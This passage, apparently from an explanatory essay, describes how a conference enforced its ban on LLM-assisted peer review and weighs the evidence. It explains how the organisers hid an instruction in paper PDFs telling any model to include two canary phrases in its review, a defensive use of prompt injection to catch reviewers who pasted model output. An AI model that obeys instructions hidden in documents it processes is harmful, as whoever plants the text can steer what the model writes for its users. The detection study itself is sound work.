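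The conference enforced the ban with a hidden marker, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to include both in its review. A person checked every match. The organisers found and deleted 795 offending reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They also rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers, 398 people, had broken the rule.

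The organisers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag even one review under the ban. But it mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer, and reviewers could learn about it during almost the whole review period. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, so many reviewers under the ban admitted using a model that the method probably missed most violations. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use.

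Such penalties may deter careless copying, and they uphold a promise made to authors. They don't establish whether a review is good, and the organisers said they were not judging that. Rejecting a reviewer's own paper also punishes co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. Conferences can assess the review itself more easily than the reviewer's private use of software. They can require reviewers to cite a passage in the paper for each major criticism, and ask them to defend the criticism when the authors reply.

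Two experiments from 2026 could add better evidence, but their results do not seem to have been published by early December. For each paper, NeurIPS planned to randomly assign consenting reviewers to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs would rate the reviews without knowing which kind they were reading. At EMNLP, a conference on language processing, a survey compares the usefulness and accuracy of reviews by different AI tools, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026).

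The NeurIPS design can separate the effect of the model from the habits of the people who choose to use one. Its main measure is still the opinion of area chairs, who may use models themselves, as Sharma and colleagues found at ICLR 2025. With the authors' consent, the conference could also plant errors in some papers and count how many each group of reviewers finds.
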